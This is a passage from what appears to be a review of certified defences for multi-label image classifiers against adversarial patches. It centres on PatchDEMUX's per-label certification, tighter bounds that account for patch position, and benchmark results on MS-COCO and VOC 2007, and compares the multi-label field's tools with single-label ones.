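*PatchDEMUX* treats a multi-label classifier as a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one per label, and protects each with a certified defence designed for single-label classifiers. The experiments use PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image with masks. If PatchCleanser certifies the answer "yes" for a label that is present, that label counts as a guaranteed true positive. If it can't certify a label, the method assumes the attacker can reverse the classifier's answer. Counting these cases gives lower limits on precision and recall under any patch of the assumed size.

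That assumption is too pessimistic when the attacker has only one patch. *PatchDEMUX* gives the example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people, in which none of the three labels can be certified:

| Position of the patch | "dog" | "bicycle" | "people" | Labels at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom left | at risk | at risk | safe | 2 |
| top | safe | safe | at risk | 1 |

The patch can't be in both places, so the attacker can remove at most two labels, and certified recall is 1/3 instead of zero. The tighter method records the positions at which each uncertified label is vulnerable, counts the vulnerable labels at each position, and takes the highest count. It does this separately for missed labels and false ones. The worst positions for the two may differ, so the combined limit can still be lower than the classifier's performance under any real patch.

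The main tests in *PatchDEMUX* used a vision transformer, 36 masks and a patch covering about 2% of the image. The table gives average precision, which the paper approximates using the precision-recall curve from 25% recall upwards.

| | MS-COCO (80 labels) | VOC 2007 (20 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| no defence, clean images | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| PatchDEMUX, clean images | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| certified, each label separately | 41.8% | 54.9% |
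| certified, one patch position | 44.9% | 56.0% |

The defence lowers scores on clean images by six points on MS-COCO and by less than four on VOC. The certified scores are much lower, particularly on MS-COCO, where many objects are small enough for a mask to hide. Training the network on partly hidden images raised the certified scores on MS-COCO by six to seven points. The VOC network was not trained this way, so its results might also improve.

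The guarantee weakens quickly as the patch gets larger. Without the extra training, certified average precision on MS-COCO fell from 51.2% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image to 38.0% at 2%, 19.7% at 8% and 6.2% at 32%.

*PatchDEMUX* argues that its guarantee makes tests with existing attacks unnecessary. Such tests can't lower the guarantee, but they would help narrow down the true average precision under the worst patch, which lies between 44.9% and 85.3% on MS-COCO. An attack would give an upper limit and show how much of that 40-point gap is real weakness.

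### The tools compared

Single-label research has shared tools for testing and improving defences. The table shows which of them have counterparts in the multi-label papers discussed here.

| Tool | Single-label | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack suite | AutoAttack | not found; the nearest is the comparison of nine attacks by Liu and colleagues |
| Public leaderboard | RobustBench | not found |
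| Independent re-evaluation of defences | Athalye and colleagues; Tramèr and colleagues | not found |
| Scaling studies | Bartoldson and colleagues | not found |
| Certificates | smoothing, bound propagation, Lipschitz networks, masking | MultiGuard (ℓ2 changes) and PatchDEMUX (patches) |

"Not found" means only that none of these papers provides or mentions such a tool. These papers are a small part of the literature, so a dedicated search for each tool might find one.

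Liu and colleagues offer their success rates as a baseline for later research, but all nine attacks they compared aimed to make the classifier output many labels, and the classifiers had no defence. A standard suite would also need attacks that hide labels, swap them, or change some while preserving others.

Independent teams have retested multi-label attacks, as the previous section described. The closest equivalent for defences is the work of Melacci and colleagues, who broke their own defence. Their openness is useful, but in single-label research, outsiders often broke defences that had survived their inventors' adaptive attacks.

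### Is it enough to defend each label separately?

Multi-label classifiers arguably don't need their own defences, because a defender can split them into binary classifiers and use existing single-label defences. PatchDEMUX is the best evidence for this view. It justifies the split by claiming that predictions for different labels are independent, which isn't true of a network that computes all its scores from shared features. But the guarantee doesn't need independence, because it holds for each label whatever happens to the others. The method can also use any better single-label patch defence developed later.

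A defence that splits the problem by label can reuse each masked image for every label, because one pass through the network gives the scores for all of them. Defending one MS-COCO label took a median of 1.45 seconds per image, and defending all 80 took 5.67 seconds, about four times as long. The network without a defence took 0.03 seconds. With 16 masks instead of 36, the time for all 80 labels fell to 1.89 seconds, while average precision dropped by at most two points. But some single-label patch defences work only with specially designed networks, and the defender would have to train a separate one for each label.

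Certifying each label separately gives a looser guarantee than certifying labels jointly. Accounting for the fact that a patch can be in only one place raised certified average precision by 3.1 points on MS-COCO and 1.1 points on VOC. In MultiGuard's test, joint certification raised certified recall by almost 15 points over the adapted single-label method. The loss from certifying labels separately therefore depends on the attack and the data, and it is small enough to ignore for patches on VOC.

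Whether the loss matters also depends on what the user needs to know. A user worried that an attacker will hide one particular label, such as "pedestrian", needs a separate certificate for that label, which MultiGuard's count of surviving labels doesn't provide. Separate certificates also give a valid limit on how many labels an attacker can change at once, but that limit may be far too pessimistic.

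Splitting the problem by label helps less with testing. Attacks on separate labels don't show how many labels a single change to the input can flip. Yang and colleagues' greedy search is the closest existing method for measuring that. AutoAttack would need changes even for one label, because its DLR loss requires at least three classes and a single label has only two.
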